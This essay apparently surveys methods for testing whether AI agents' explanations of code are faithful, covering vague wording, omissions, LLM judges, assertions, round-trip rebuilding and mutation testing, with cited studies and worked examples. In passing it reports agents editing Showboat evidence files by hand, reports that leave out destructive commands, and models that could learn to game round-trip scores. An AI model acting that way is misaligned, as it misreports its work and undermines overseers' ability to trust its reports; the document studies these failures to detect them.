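### Vague words

Agents often write that code "handles errors", "validates input" or "works robustly". Under the definition, such phrases are often sound, but only because they allow nearly any behavior. Suppose the payment service goes down during an order. The shop's code could show an error message, try again, or silently record the order as paid. A generous reader might accept any of these as handling the error, though the difference matters to the shop. In its bug study, *Guiding Human Validation* describes silently returning a fallback value when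 the user expected an error report as a typical way for a model to depart from what the user wanted.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of language models' indifference to truth, classes ambiguous wording that evades specifics as "weasel words". A model's wording can be evasive even if the model doesn't intend to evade anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) supplies a good test, although it is about explanations of a model's internal states. A check has to be able to refute an explanation, since otherwise almost anything would count as one. For a sentence about code, a person can ask what the program would have to do to make the sentence false. "If the payment service doesn't answer within five seconds, the customer sees an error and pays nothing" passes easily. "Handles errors" fails, and the reader should ask for a more specific explanation.

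### Omissions, simplifications and scope

A harder case is a true summary that leaves out the one dangerous branch. For example, a clean-up script might delete temporary files older than 30 days and, when the disk is full, also delete customers' uploads. The agent writes, "It deletes temporary files older than 30 days." For a program like this, the input has to include the files that exist before it runs, and the output has to include the files that remain.

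Taken literally, the sentence is true but incomplete. The definition also weighs all pairs equally, so if the disk is full once in a million runs, the omission looks tiny. But an ordinary reader will take the sentence to mean that the script deletes nothing else. On that reading it is unsound, because the script does delete something else whenever the disk is full. The agent's report to the shop owner, "Orders over €50 now ship free", had the same defect on a small scale, since an order of exactly €50 also ships free.

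The ordinary reading of an explanation is the better one to judge by, because people act on what they took a sentence to mean. But two readers may understand a sentence differently, and running the program can't settle which of them is right. The ordinary reading does provide a workable test for omissions: leaving something out is unfaithful when the reader would conclude from the text that the code doesn't contain it.

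Anthropic draws a similar line in its published guidelines for Claude's character. Claude should never create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis, but it has only a weak duty to volunteer information. By that standard, an agent may leave out the format of the log file but not the deleted uploads. Whether it left them out deliberately greatly affects how far to trust the agent, but not whether the description is faithful to the program. For work reports, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also ignores motive, and counts it as a failure if an agent runs a destructive command and never mentions it.

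A good teacher leaves things out too, and sometimes starts with a statement that isn't quite true. "Two dollars a day" would be a sensible first sentence for a new member of staff. It may teach more than a sound explanation, which is a reason not to judge explanations by soundness alone. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about models explaining their own answers, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. Someone who believes "two dollars a day" will predict 11 of the 15 fees correctly, while someone who knows only "never more than 20" can do little more than guess.

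Stating the scope removes most of the conflict. "Two dollars a day for the first ten days" is as easy to remember and lets the reader make the same 11 correct predictions, but it is consistent with everything the program does. The scope works like a precondition in Huang and colleagues' definition, so the explanation is exact for the first ten days and allows any output for other inputs. The reader can also tell which cases to ask about.

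Words such as "usually" and "basically" are poor ways to limit a claim's scope, because the reader can't tell which cases are the exceptions. Under Anthropic's guidelines, an answer counts as honest if it is accurate within a framework that is clear from the context, and experienced programmers share many such frameworks. A beginner, or a shop owner who doesn't program, may not know that the answer assumes one. An agent can also narrow the scope until the claim is true but useless, as in "books returned on time cost nothing". It should mention anything outside the scope that could hurt someone. For the clean-up script, it need only add "and when the disk is full, it deletes customers' uploads as well".

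## Testing an explanation against the running program

One call to `late_fee` is enough to refute the claim that it charges "two dollars a day". Yet much research on machine-written code explanations relies on checks that never run the code. Testing an explanation by running the code requires a working installation, suitable inputs and some way to turn a sentence into a test, whereas a short script can compare two texts.

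### Comparing words

The best-known text comparison is BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference for `late_fee` is "two dollars a day, at most 20". The false explanation "two dollars a day, at least 20" scores well because it differs by only one word. "The fee grows by $2 daily until it reaches $20" is true but scores badly, since it shares almost no wording with the reference.

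*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) gives a real example of accurate descriptions that scored badly. A programmer had replaced the name `localhost` with the address `127.0.0.1`, and three descriptions by Google's Gemini Pro all reported this. They averaged less than 2 points out of 100 because they were scored against a reviewer's comment about checking whether another program had finished.

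In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) read 141 comments that GPT-3.5 had written for Java functions and marked each one as accurate or inaccurate. The BLEU scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. Eight other automatic checks did no better at telling them apart, including one that asked GPT-3.5 whether the comment fitted the code.

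### Tracing names and measuring confidence

Another check is whether the names in an explanation appear in the code. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) uses a parser, a program that breaks code into its parts, to list the functions, variables and types in a piece of Java. A language model lists the names in the summary, and a script compares the two lists. A sentence in the summary is suspect if it contains a name that isn't in the code's list. For each matched name, a model judges whether the sentences that mention it fit the code.

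One of their examples is a function called `getJobID` that takes a job's name and always returns -1. A small IBM model generated a description from the function's name, in which the function connects to a database, looks up the job and stores a `jobStatus`. Tracing exposes the fabrication because the code contains no `jobStatus`.

Maharaj and colleagues collected 411 summaries by seven models, and 130 of them described at least one name wrongly. With GPT-4o judging the matched names, their method reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors that get flagged, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored only 0.28 when given the code and the whole summary at once. *Hallucinations in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.95 for a newer detector that also starts from names, but only for summaries by one small model.

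Matching names can't catch a false statement about something that exists. "`late_fee` multiplies `days` by two" makes the same mistake as "two dollars a day", but both names in it are real, so catching the mistake depends on the model that reads the sentence. The method can also skip a sentence that writes the type `PreparedStatement` as the ordinary words "prepared statement", and it flags correct summaries that add detail the code doesn't spell out.

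Agents mostly have to describe changes, and a diff shows only fragments of the code. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had three small models write review comments and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes. Between 43% and 47% of the review comments contained something unsupported or illogical, or failed to review the change at all, compared with 14% to 22% of the commit messages. One commit message announced a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the change was for versions below 3. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives an example of a comment that warns of an attack through database queries in a change that touches no queries. Liu and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters, so their error rates are no guide to those of current agents.

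The same study tried to detect bad messages from signals such as how confident the model was in its own words and how strongly those words depended on the diff. Given one bad and one good message picked at random, the best single signal ranked the bad one as more suspicious 57% of the time for review comments and 62% for commit messages, compared with 50% by chance. Combining signals raised these figures to 69% and 75%. That might help a team decide which messages to read first, but the signals don't identify which claim is false, and a model can be very confident about a misreading.

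### Asking another model

A second model can read the code and the explanation and judge whether they match. The best evidence on this comes from studies in which models judged whether code met a written requirement. Those models also compared a text with a program, but a mismatch meant that the code was wrong rather than the text.

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They gave three models each requirement with a correct solution and asked whether the code met it. The right answer was always yes. In one version the models gave only a verdict, in another they also explained it, and in a third they also had to fix any code they rejected. On HumanEval, they recognised this share of the correct programs:

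| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

Jin and Chen concluded that asking models for explanations and fixes makes them treat the code as faulty. GPT-4o did much better, at 85.4%, when it first had to describe what was required and what the code did, and then compare the two.

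This study contained no faulty code, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In March 2026, the two researchers published a larger study of five models, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, which paired every correct program with a faulty one. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it had to explain and fix, but it stopped accepting faulty ones. Nearly half of the reasons the five models gave for rejecting correct code were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could test.

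A replication in November 2026 makes the results look very different. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave the same programs to six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the answer key. The tests released for MBPP defined their checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. Many programs labelled correct were also wrong. Farrag confirmed 39 further defects by examining programs that the models had rejected, and in 29 of these cases a model had named the actual defect.

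| Scoring | Models | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer key | Jin and Chen's five | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Original answer key | Farrag's six | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Corrected answer key | Farrag's six | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The claim that models can't judge short functions is out of date. With the corrected key, the newer models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs. Farrag searched hardest among the programs that models had rejected, which favours the models, and the corrected set also includes Java versions of some tasks. But even under the original key, the newer models rejected only about a third as many correct programs as the older ones did.

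If these rates carried over to explanations, a judge that also had to explain and fix would be useful but not decisive. Suppose 10 out of 100 explanations are false. The judge would flag nearly all 10, along with about 5 of the 90 true ones, so about a third of its flags would be false alarms. Short functions with planted bugs are also much easier to judge than a three-thousand-line change, and the judge may misread the code in the same way the agent did.

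A verdict is more useful when it includes an example. In Farrag's study, Claude Haiku rejected a function that should find the largest number that divides two others. Its verdict included the example of 35 and 21, for which the function calls itself with 14 and 21 and then keeps repeating that call. Anyone can check this by running the function on 35 and 21, without trusting the model.

### Turning each claim into an assertion

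Some explanations can be tested in the same way from the start. Someone splits the explanation into separate claims, writes each claim as an assertion, and runs the assertions on many inputs. For "two dollars a day", the test is two lines long:

```
for days in range(15):
    assert late_fee(days) == 2 * days
```

The loop goes through 0 to 14 days and stops with an error at day 11, where the claim predicts 22 dollars but the function returns 20. The error identifies both the false sentence and an input that refutes it, which none of the text comparisons can do.

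Kang and colleagues automated this procedure and called it document testing. A model reads a comment and rewrites its claims in the form "WHEN this condition holds, THEN the function does that". It then writes three tests for each claim, and an ordinary program runs them. The model sees the function's name and inputs but not its body. If it could read the body, it might write tests that fit the code and pass even when the comment is wrong.

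In one success, the model wrote a test for a comment's claim that a table lookup returns an empty value if the column doesn't exist. The test looked up a column called "UnknownCol", and the function raised an error instead. A developer could see from the failed test which part of the comment was wrong.

The overall results were modest. Each comment got a score based on how many of its tests passed and failed. When an accurate comment was compared with an inaccurate one, the accurate one scored higher about 67% of the time. Rejecting every comment below a certain score would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments but also 28% of the accurate ones. The scoring worked best when a failed test counted at least ten times as much as a passed one. This makes sense, since one false claim is enough to make a comment inaccurate.

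Some tests failed for reasons other than a false comment. One needed a file that didn't exist. Another was based on a comment saying only that a function was no longer supported and might disappear in a future version, but the test assumed that calling the function has no effect. GPT-3.5 wrote these tests, and a current model would probably translate comments more reliably. A failed test would still show only that the program's behavior doesn't match the assertion, so somebody has to check that the assertion matches the sentence it was translated from.

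Passing tests don't reveal omissions either. The claim "never more than 20" passes on every input. The claim "it deletes temporary files older than 30 days" passes for the clean-up script, even though the script also deletes customers' uploads when the disk is full. To catch that omission, the tester has to add the claim an ordinary reader would infer, "it deletes nothing else", and run the script with a full disk.

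### How many inputs are enough

The agent in the library example had tried its function on 1, 3 and 7 days. All three results agreed with "two dollars a day" because the claim only fails from day 11. Choosing inputs at random avoids such unlucky or convenient selection and lets a tester calculate how likely the tests are to miss a mistake.

"Two dollars a day" is wrong on 4 of the 15 inputs, so a random test misses the mistake with probability 11/15. If the tests are independent, all five out of five miss it with probability (11/15)⁵, or about 21%. With ten tests, the probability drops to about 4.5%. In general, if a claim fails on a share *p* of the inputs, *n* random tests all miss the failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it:

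| Share of inputs on which the claim fails | Random tests needed |
|---|---|
| 4 in 15 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

For rare failures, the number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. Three thousand runs of `late_fee` take a fraction of a second, so running time hardly matters for a small function, but it matters a lot if every run has to start a web shop and place an order.

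By the same calculation, if 3,000 random tests all pass, then either the claim fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 inputs or the tester was unlucky in a way that happens at most 5% of the time. This bound only applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If most readers return their books within a week, tests that copy the library's real traffic will rarely include a book that is 12 days late. Those tests can be used to estimate how often the explanation misleads staff in practice, but tests spread evenly over all possible delays are better for finding the mistake. Neither kind of test is much help against an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random.

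Chosen inputs can expose mistakes far better than random ones. Someone who reads `min(2 * days, 20)` will try 10 and 11 days, and the test with 11 days will reveal the mistake. Even without the code, a careful tester would try zero, a negative number, a very large number, and the values on either side of any limit in the explanation. An order of exactly €50 would have exposed the mistake in "orders over €50 ship free". Random tests are a good supplement for cases that nobody thought of.

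### Rebuilding the program from the explanation

Assertions check whether an explanation is sound. The round-trip test also gives some evidence of whether it is complete. One model explains a program, and another model, or the same one in a fresh session, writes a new program from the explanation without seeing the original. A tester then runs both programs on the same inputs. The original's outputs are the expected answers, so the tester can use thousands of random inputs without working out any results by hand.

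A function rebuilt from "never more than 20" might charge one dollar a day, and it will differ from the original for almost every delay. A function rebuilt from "two dollars a day" will charge 24 dollars for 12 days instead of 20. A function rebuilt from "two dollars a day, at most 20" should match the original for every delay from 0 to 14 days.

Allamanis and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the idea as a way to compare models without paying people to write reference answers. They borrowed it from a common software test that compresses a file, unpacks it and checks that nothing has changed. For each piece of code, a model wrote three descriptions of at most 128 characters and rebuilt the code once from each. The score was the share of rebuilt versions that passed the existing tests. On HumanEval, Gemini Pro scored 35% and DeepSeekCoder, the best model in the study, scored 40%. These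 scores correlated closely with the models' ordinary programming scores. The results are from early 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

In one example from an open-source library, the method exposed an omission. The code discards the oldest item in a list only when the list is full. One of Gemini's descriptions explained the discarding but not the condition, so the rebuilt code discarded an item every time and failed. Every statement in that description may have been true of the lines it covered, and an assertion testing each statement could have passed.

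When the explanation describes an edit, a model gets the old code and the description and has to produce the new code. Gemini Pro reproduced the new code exactly for 13% of a sample of 1,000 edits. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it rejects code that behaves identically but uses a different variable name. Allamanis and colleagues would have preferred to run tests, but had none for these edits.

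The 2023 benchmark HumanEvalExplain is a simpler form of the same test, without the repeated sampling. Computing teachers have also marked students this way. A student explains a function in plain English, a model writes code from the explanation, and the student's mark depends on how that code performs on tests.

### How a round trip can mislead

A model that rebuilds a program from an explanation may fill in what the explanation leaves out. "Two dollars a day, at most 20" doesn't cover books that come back early. The original function charges nothing for them, but a literal reading gives a fee of minus 6 dollars for a book returned three days early. A good programmer would assume that libraries don't pay people for early returns and add the missing check. If the model does the same, the two programs agree, and the explanation passes the test even though it omits the case. A student who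 forgets to mention a case can benefit in the same way.

Allamanis and colleagues measured the guessing by replacing the description with a placeholder, "TODO: Implement", and leaving the surrounding code in place. They call the difference in pass rates the lift:

lift = pass rate with the description − pass rate with the placeholder

For Gemini Pro on HumanEval, the lift accounted for about 20 percentage points of the 35% pass rate. The model therefore got about 15% of the functions right without a description, presumably because a name like `is_palindrome` reveals the task. For the weakest model in the study, the lift was slightly negative, so its descriptions were no better than the placeholder. Stronger models make fewer mistakes when they rebuild code, but they are also better at guessing, so the comparison with a placeholder matters more now than it did in 2024.

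An explanation can also pass by restating the code in English. The sentence "If days is less than or equal to zero, return zero, otherwise return the smaller of two times days and twenty" makes rebuilding trivial. It is faithful, but a librarian who can't follow the code will get little from it. Allamanis and colleagues warned that a model trained to maximise the round-trip score could learn to recite the code. Their length limit makes this harder for long programs, but the whole body of `late_fee` fits into about 50 characters.

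A true and complete explanation can also fail because the model makes a mistake when rebuilding the program. Khatib and colleagues rejected the method for this reason. They were checking whether a summary reflected one small deliberate change to a program, such as a different comparison sign, and feared that mistakes in rebuilding would hide the answer, so they compared the summaries by hand. Their objection is convincing for such a small detail but weaker when an explanation omits a whole rule, since most rebuilt versions would then go wrong in the same place.

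The comparison is also unreliable if its tests miss faults. Farrag found that 35 of the 40 faulty QuixBugs programs and 12 of the 164 faulty HumanEval programs passed the tests in Jin and Chen's release. A poor explanation could also pass if the rebuilt program only had to satisfy those tests.

A team can learn more by rebuilding the program from the explanation several times and comparing the versions. If the explanation says "orders over €50 ship free" but the shop's code uses `>=`, most models would write `>`, and a test with an order of exactly €50 would show the difference. Some versions might compare 50 with the price before vouchers and others with the price after, which would show the owner that the explanation doesn't specify which price to use, whichever version matches the shop. If all the versions use the same price, though, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

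### Walkthroughs made from real output

The methods so far test an explanation after somebody has written it. Willison built a tool called Showboat that lets an agent collect evidence while it writes. Willison (2026) explains in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* that he wanted agents to demonstrate their work to him with as few opportunities to cheat as possible.

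The agent builds a document by giving Showboat one command at a time. `note` adds a paragraph of the agent's own text. `exec` runs a command on the computer and adds the command and its output to the document. `image` does the same for a picture, such as a screenshot of a web page. A document about `late_fee` could contain the sentence "the fee stops at 20 dollars", followed by a command that calls the function with 12 days, and then the result, 20.

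Willison also used the tool on a program he had not read, a slide presentation app that he had vibe coded for a talk. After publishing the code, he realised that he didn't know how it worked. In *Linear walkthroughs*, he describes how he asked a new session of Claude Code to read the source and explain it in a Showboat document. He told it to insert code with commands such as `sed`, `grep` and `cat`, which copy text exactly from a file, whereas a model that retypes code from memory can introduce mistakes. The document covered all six source files, and Willison reported that he learned a lot from it.

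If the agent uses the tool properly, readers can rely on the quoted code having been in the file when the command ran, and on the output being what the command produced. This prevents a hard-to-spot error in which an accurate explanation appears with a slightly altered copy of the code.

The text between the commands has no such guarantee, and real output next to a claim makes the claim more convincing even when the output doesn't test it. For example, an agent could quote `return min(2 * days, 20)` correctly and write "this charges two dollars a day" underneath. That sentence is false because the charge is capped at 20 dollars, but showing the real results for 1, 3 and 7 days, which are all below the cap, would make it look proven.

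Even the output is reliable only if the agent doesn't bypass the tool. A Showboat document is a text file, and Willison has seen agents edit it directly, which can leave results that no command produced. A `verify` command reruns everything in the document and checks whether the output has changed, though Willison has doubts about its design. `verify` should expose an invented fee, because `late_fee` always gives the same answer for the same delay. It is less useful for a command that prints the time or fetches a web page, whose real output can change between runs.

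Rerunning a document could also show when it has gone out of date. If the library raises the limit to 30 dollars, the old output for 12 days will no longer match, though the sentence above it will stay the same. An agent can check the text more directly by putting an assertion after each claim. For the claim about the limit, the assertion would test every delay from 0 to 14 days. This would verify the claim for those 15 inputs, but a claim about every possible input needs a proof.

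## Changing the code to see whether the explanation changes

A model can describe a familiar algorithm correctly without reading the code closely. If a function is named `merge_sort` and starts by splitting a list in two, a model trained on thousands of merge sorts can guess the rest. Its description will pass every test if the function is an ordinary merge sort. To find out whether the model would notice an unusual one, a tester can make one small change to what the code does and ask for a new explanation in a fresh session.

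Each changed copy of the code is called a mutant. The term comes from mutation testing, in which programmers add small faults to a program to see whether its tests catch them. Here the tester adds faults to see whether an explanation reflects them.

### Three mutants of late_fee

The library's `late_fee` function charges nothing for a book that comes back on time or early, and otherwise two dollars a day up to 20 dollars. Here are three possible edits:

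| Edit | Delays from 0 to 14 days for which the fee changes |
|---|---|
| Raise the cap from 20 to 25 | 11 to 14 days |
| Replace `days <= 0` with `days < 0` | none |
| Delete the check for `days <= 0` and its `return 0` | none |

The higher cap raises the fee for a book 12 days late from 20 dollars to 24. If a model writes "two dollars a day, at most 20" before and after this edit, it has missed the new cap. If it writes "two dollars a day" both times, it has left out the cap.

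After the edit from `<=` to `<`, the last line of the function calculates the fee for a book with a delay of 0 days, but the fee is still 0 because 2 times 0 is 0. A mutant that behaves like the original on every input is called an equivalent mutant, and a test that required a new explanation for it would penalise a model for correctly giving the same one. Deleting the check is also harmless for delays of 0 to 14 days, but the fee for a book returned three days early becomes minus 6 dollars. Whether that mutant is equivalent depends on whether the library ever calls the function for early returns.

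Studies put equivalent mutants at between 4% and 39% of all mutants, according to Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*. No algorithm can find them all, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly for every pair. Some methods still find many of them. For example, a tester can compile both versions and check whether the machine instructions are identical. On 3,302 Java and 1,088 C mutants, Shu and colleagues got better results from language models than from older methods, especially when they had trained the models on this task. For a function with few possible inputs, it is simpler to run both versions on all of them.

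### What GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 missed

Khatib and colleagues tried the idea in 624 evaluations on 62 Python programs. They made three kinds of change by hand. Statement mutations delete, repeat or move lines, value mutations alter constants or parameters, and decision mutations swap arithmetic or logical operators. They asked the model to explain each version in plain English, using a new session each time. The model passed if a person comparing its explanations of the original and the mutant could tell what had changed.

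The researchers began with 12 programs that GPT-4 had largely written, and had GPT-4 explain 324 mutants of them. Its results got much worse as the programs became more complex:

| Type of program | Changes that showed in GPT-4's explanations |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| One class (a bundle of data and functions) | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with parts that run at the same time | 17.3% |

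Two of the researchers graded these explanations independently and agreed on 96.6% of them. Neither the kind of change nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference. Program length did, with a median of 60 lines where GPT-4 passed and 116 where it failed. Some of the decline may therefore be because an explanation of a long program can't mention every line unless it is very long too.

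One failure, mentioned earlier, involved a function called `get_min`. It returned the first and smallest element of a list called a heap until the researchers changed its last line:

```
 def get_min(self):
     if not self.heap:
         return None
-    return self.heap[0]
+    return self.heap[-1]
```

Position -1 is the end of the list, so for the heap [1, 5, 2] the mutant returns 2 instead of 1. GPT-4 still wrote that the function returns the smallest element.

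GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with other programs. In a merge sort, the researchers deleted the line that moves a counter forward, and GPT-4 still wrote that the counter moves forward. In a hash table, a standard structure for looking things up, they changed a division into a multiplication, and GPT-4 still described the division. Text inside the program also misled it. One function printed customers' names and wallet balances, and its mutant printed their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ". GPT-4 reported that the mutant printed wallet balances.

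In other failures, GPT-4 left out relevant behavior without writing anything false. For example, one mutant of a search function no longer returned its result, which would break the rest of the program, but neither explanation mentioned what the function returns.

The researchers then took 50 human-written programs from LBPP, a set of fairly hard programming problems, and made one change of each kind to every program. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 explained the same 150 mutants:

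| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 did better on the LBPP programs than its average of 38.9% on the first 12 programs, which Khatib and colleagues attribute to the LBPP programs' simpler structure. But most of the LBPP programs are single functions, and GPT-4 had scored 76.5% on single functions from the first set. On programs of similar structure, it did considerably worse when people had written the code. The LBPP problems were harder, and GPT-4 may also be better at explaining its own code.

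GPT-5.2 missed 22 changes, 12 of them statement mutations. When it did report a change, it described the change as an error in more than 48% of cases, using words such as "bug" or "will crash". A person responsible for the code would want to know about such errors. The researchers suspect, though, that the model may be recognising departures from a well-known pattern rather than working out what the code does. If so, the result may not apply to ordinary business rules. There is no standard maximum fee for a library, so a model can't recognise 25 as a mistake, but it also can't fall back on a standard answer and has to read the number in the code.

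Both models are now old, as is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which made similar mistakes in a check of four samples. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from late 2026, and GPT-5.2 was not tested on the multi-class programs on which GPT-4 did worst.

### What counts as noticing a change

The experiment scores a false statement and an omission the same, and the paper doesn't count them separately. But they affect a reader differently. Someone who believes that the altered `get_min` returns the smallest element will write faulty code that relies on it, while someone who doesn't know what a function returns can ask. For the most complex programs, many of the explanations outside the 17.3% may have been true but too general to show the change.

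Even a true explanation that states its scope can fail this test. "Two dollars a day for the first ten days" is true of `late_fee` whether the cap is 20 or 25, but a grader looking for the new cap would have to fail it.

A model can also pass without explaining much. In one mutant, a merge sort does its work only if the list has more than two elements, instead of more than one. GPT-4 wrote that the function checks whether the length is greater than 2, and the researchers counted this as a success. But that sentence only restates the line of code. Anyone using the function needs to know that it no longer sorts a list of two, so it returns [2, 1] unchanged. Khatib and colleagues themselves observe that both models often reported a change and then described the result as if it were intended.

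Human grading is also slow, and one person graded all the LBPP explanations. The researchers suggest testing whether a model could do the grading. Another option is to turn the new explanation into assertions and run them on both versions. For example, "Two dollars a day, at most 25" becomes a check that the fee equals `min(2 * days, 25)` for every delay from 0 to 14 days. The mutant passes this check, and the original fails it at day 11. This would reward a model for describing the new behaviour rather than repeating the edited line. It also avoids the rebuilding mistakes that can spoil a round-trip test.

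### Changing only the names

The opposite experiment renames things in the code consistently, which doesn't change what the program does. A faithful description of the program's behaviour should therefore stay the same.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a piece of code with names from an unrelated piece. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, often described what the borrowed names suggested. Changing the prompt or training the models further did not remove the effect. The same effect may explain the `get_min` case, since the function kept its name after it stopped returning the minimum. A tester could check this by giving the same mutant a neutral name such as `func0`.

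In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed the meaning from names in code. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game when the code had its original names. Without them, it described line by line how the program updated a grid. Its average score for summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Its score for summaries of competitive programming solutions, where most names are only a letter or two, fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

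The large drop is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, partly on whether they captured the program's purpose. Meaningful names are often the best evidence of that purpose in the code, so deleting them removes information the model can't fully recover. A line-by-line account of a grid may not be very useful, but it can be entirely faithful to the program. Shen and colleagues' results are more worrying because their models moved towards describing a different program.

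### Keeping the description fixed

*Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs* (Li and Shin, 2024) changes the code but keeps the description. The model gets a correct description of the original code along with a mutant, and has to determine whether the two match. For `late_fee`, the input would pair "two dollars a day, at most 20" with code that caps the fee at 25. The answer is a single digit, so a script can grade it.

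They tested 2,400 mutants in six programming languages. GPT-4 missed the mismatch in 357 of them, and GPT-3.5 missed it in about two thirds. When the prompt included one worked example, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 33% to 85%.

That jump may overstate how much the model improved. The correct answer was "does not match" in the worked example and in every scored pair, so an example that only made the model more likely to give that answer would have raised its score. The procedure also uses only descriptions that the model first accepted as matching the original code. If a model wrongly rejects a correct program, the program drops out of the test and the mistake doesn't lower the score.

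This kind of test suits a reviewer, or an agent that looks for comments left outdated by a code change. It is less suited to an agent that has to explain code, because spotting a mismatch with a precise description is easier than deciding what to describe. Farrag found in a replication that newer models do much better on the test.

### False alarms

A test that includes only edits that change a program's behaviour can mislead badly, because a model that always reports a change will catch every one. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) show this in *SCRBench*. They gave five models 4,500 pairs of short Python programs and asked whether the two programs in each pair behaved alike. Each pair differed by one to five edits. In half of the pairs, one edit changed the behaviour, and in the rest none did.

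GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, gave the right answer for 99.33% of the pairs that behaved differently but only 11.64% of those that behaved alike. Its overall accuracy was 55.49%, little better than guessing, but a test containing only pairs that behaved differently would have put it level with the best models. This prompt also included a worked example with a pair that behaved differently. Without the example, the model recognised 31.16% of the pairs that behaved alike, which strengthens the suspicion about GPT-3.5's sudden improvement.

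The researchers also told the models that a pair behaved differently and asked which type of edit was responsible. Mistral-Small-24B had judged 94.71% of the pairs correctly but named the right edit only 54.44% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 94% with one edit to about 35% with five. An agent's change often mixes renamed variables and tidied loops with one line that matters, and an explanation has to identify that line. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the five models on this task, was right 97.07% of the time, so not all models share the weakness. The study didn't include any of the leading models.

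Some newer models still raise false alarms on unfamiliar code. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models pairs of equivalent programs in two small invented languages and asked whether the programs in each pair were equivalent. GPT-6.1-Sol got all 200 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 18 wrong, and GPT-6-Luna got 43 wrong, mostly in a language where loops run while their condition is false.

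A correct verdict can also come with a false explanation, so a test of the verdict alone can miss the error. In one pair, both programs computed a row of pixels, but one reset two variables at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next. Opus correctly judged the programs equivalent, but wrote in its reasoning that the variables had the same values in both programs at the start of every round of the loop. The researchers traced one run by hand and found a value of 0 in one program at that point and 5 in the other.

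### From planted changes to a codebase

Planted changes may be easier to spot than real faults. For example, a reversed comparison in a merge sort clashes with the code around it. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* reports a bug study in which faulty code from models mostly followed the request but carried out a slightly different intention, such as filtering out records that the user wanted to keep. Such code may look correct. Khatib and colleagues reply that they are not trying to imitate typical bugs and only need the behaviour to change. That defence is fair if the aim is to see whether an explanation follows the code, but weaker if somebody uses the score to predict how many real bugs explanations will reveal.

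The researchers suggest using changes from real projects instead. *SemaDiff* (2026) offers a way to sort them by generating code that calls the changed part of a program, running the same tests on the old and new versions, and treating the change as harmless if the results agree. This could supply realistic edits of both kinds, though the results can agree even when the program's behavior has changed. For example, if the tests of `late_fee` used only 1, 3 and 7 days, this method would label the higher cap as harmless.

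A larger problem is that the meaning of one function can depend on the rest of the codebase. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) discusses an AI-generated security report about cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to the report, one line could write past the end of its allotted memory if the program didn't properly check the input's length. Whether this was right depended on code outside the fragment containing that line.

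The same is true of the library. Suppose it treats a book as lost after ten days and never calls `late_fee` for longer delays. Raising the cap then changes the function but not what any borrower pays, so an explanation of the function should change and an explanation of the library's charges should not. If the cap is in a separate settings file, someone can raise it without editing the function, and a model that is given only the function can't report the new amount.

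### A fairer score

A fair test of an explainer would mix edits that change behaviour with edits that don't, including equivalent mutants and renamed variables. It would also record what kind of mistake the model made. For `late_fee`, the results might look like this:

| Edit | New explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap raised to 25 | "Two dollars a day, at most 25" | change reported |
| Cap raised to 25 | "Two dollars a day, at most 20" | false statement |
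| Cap raised to 25 | "Two dollars a day for the first ten days" | true, but silent about the change |
| `<=` replaced with `<` | "Two dollars a day, at most 20" | correct |
| `<=` replaced with `<` | "Books returned on time now cost two dollars" | false alarm |

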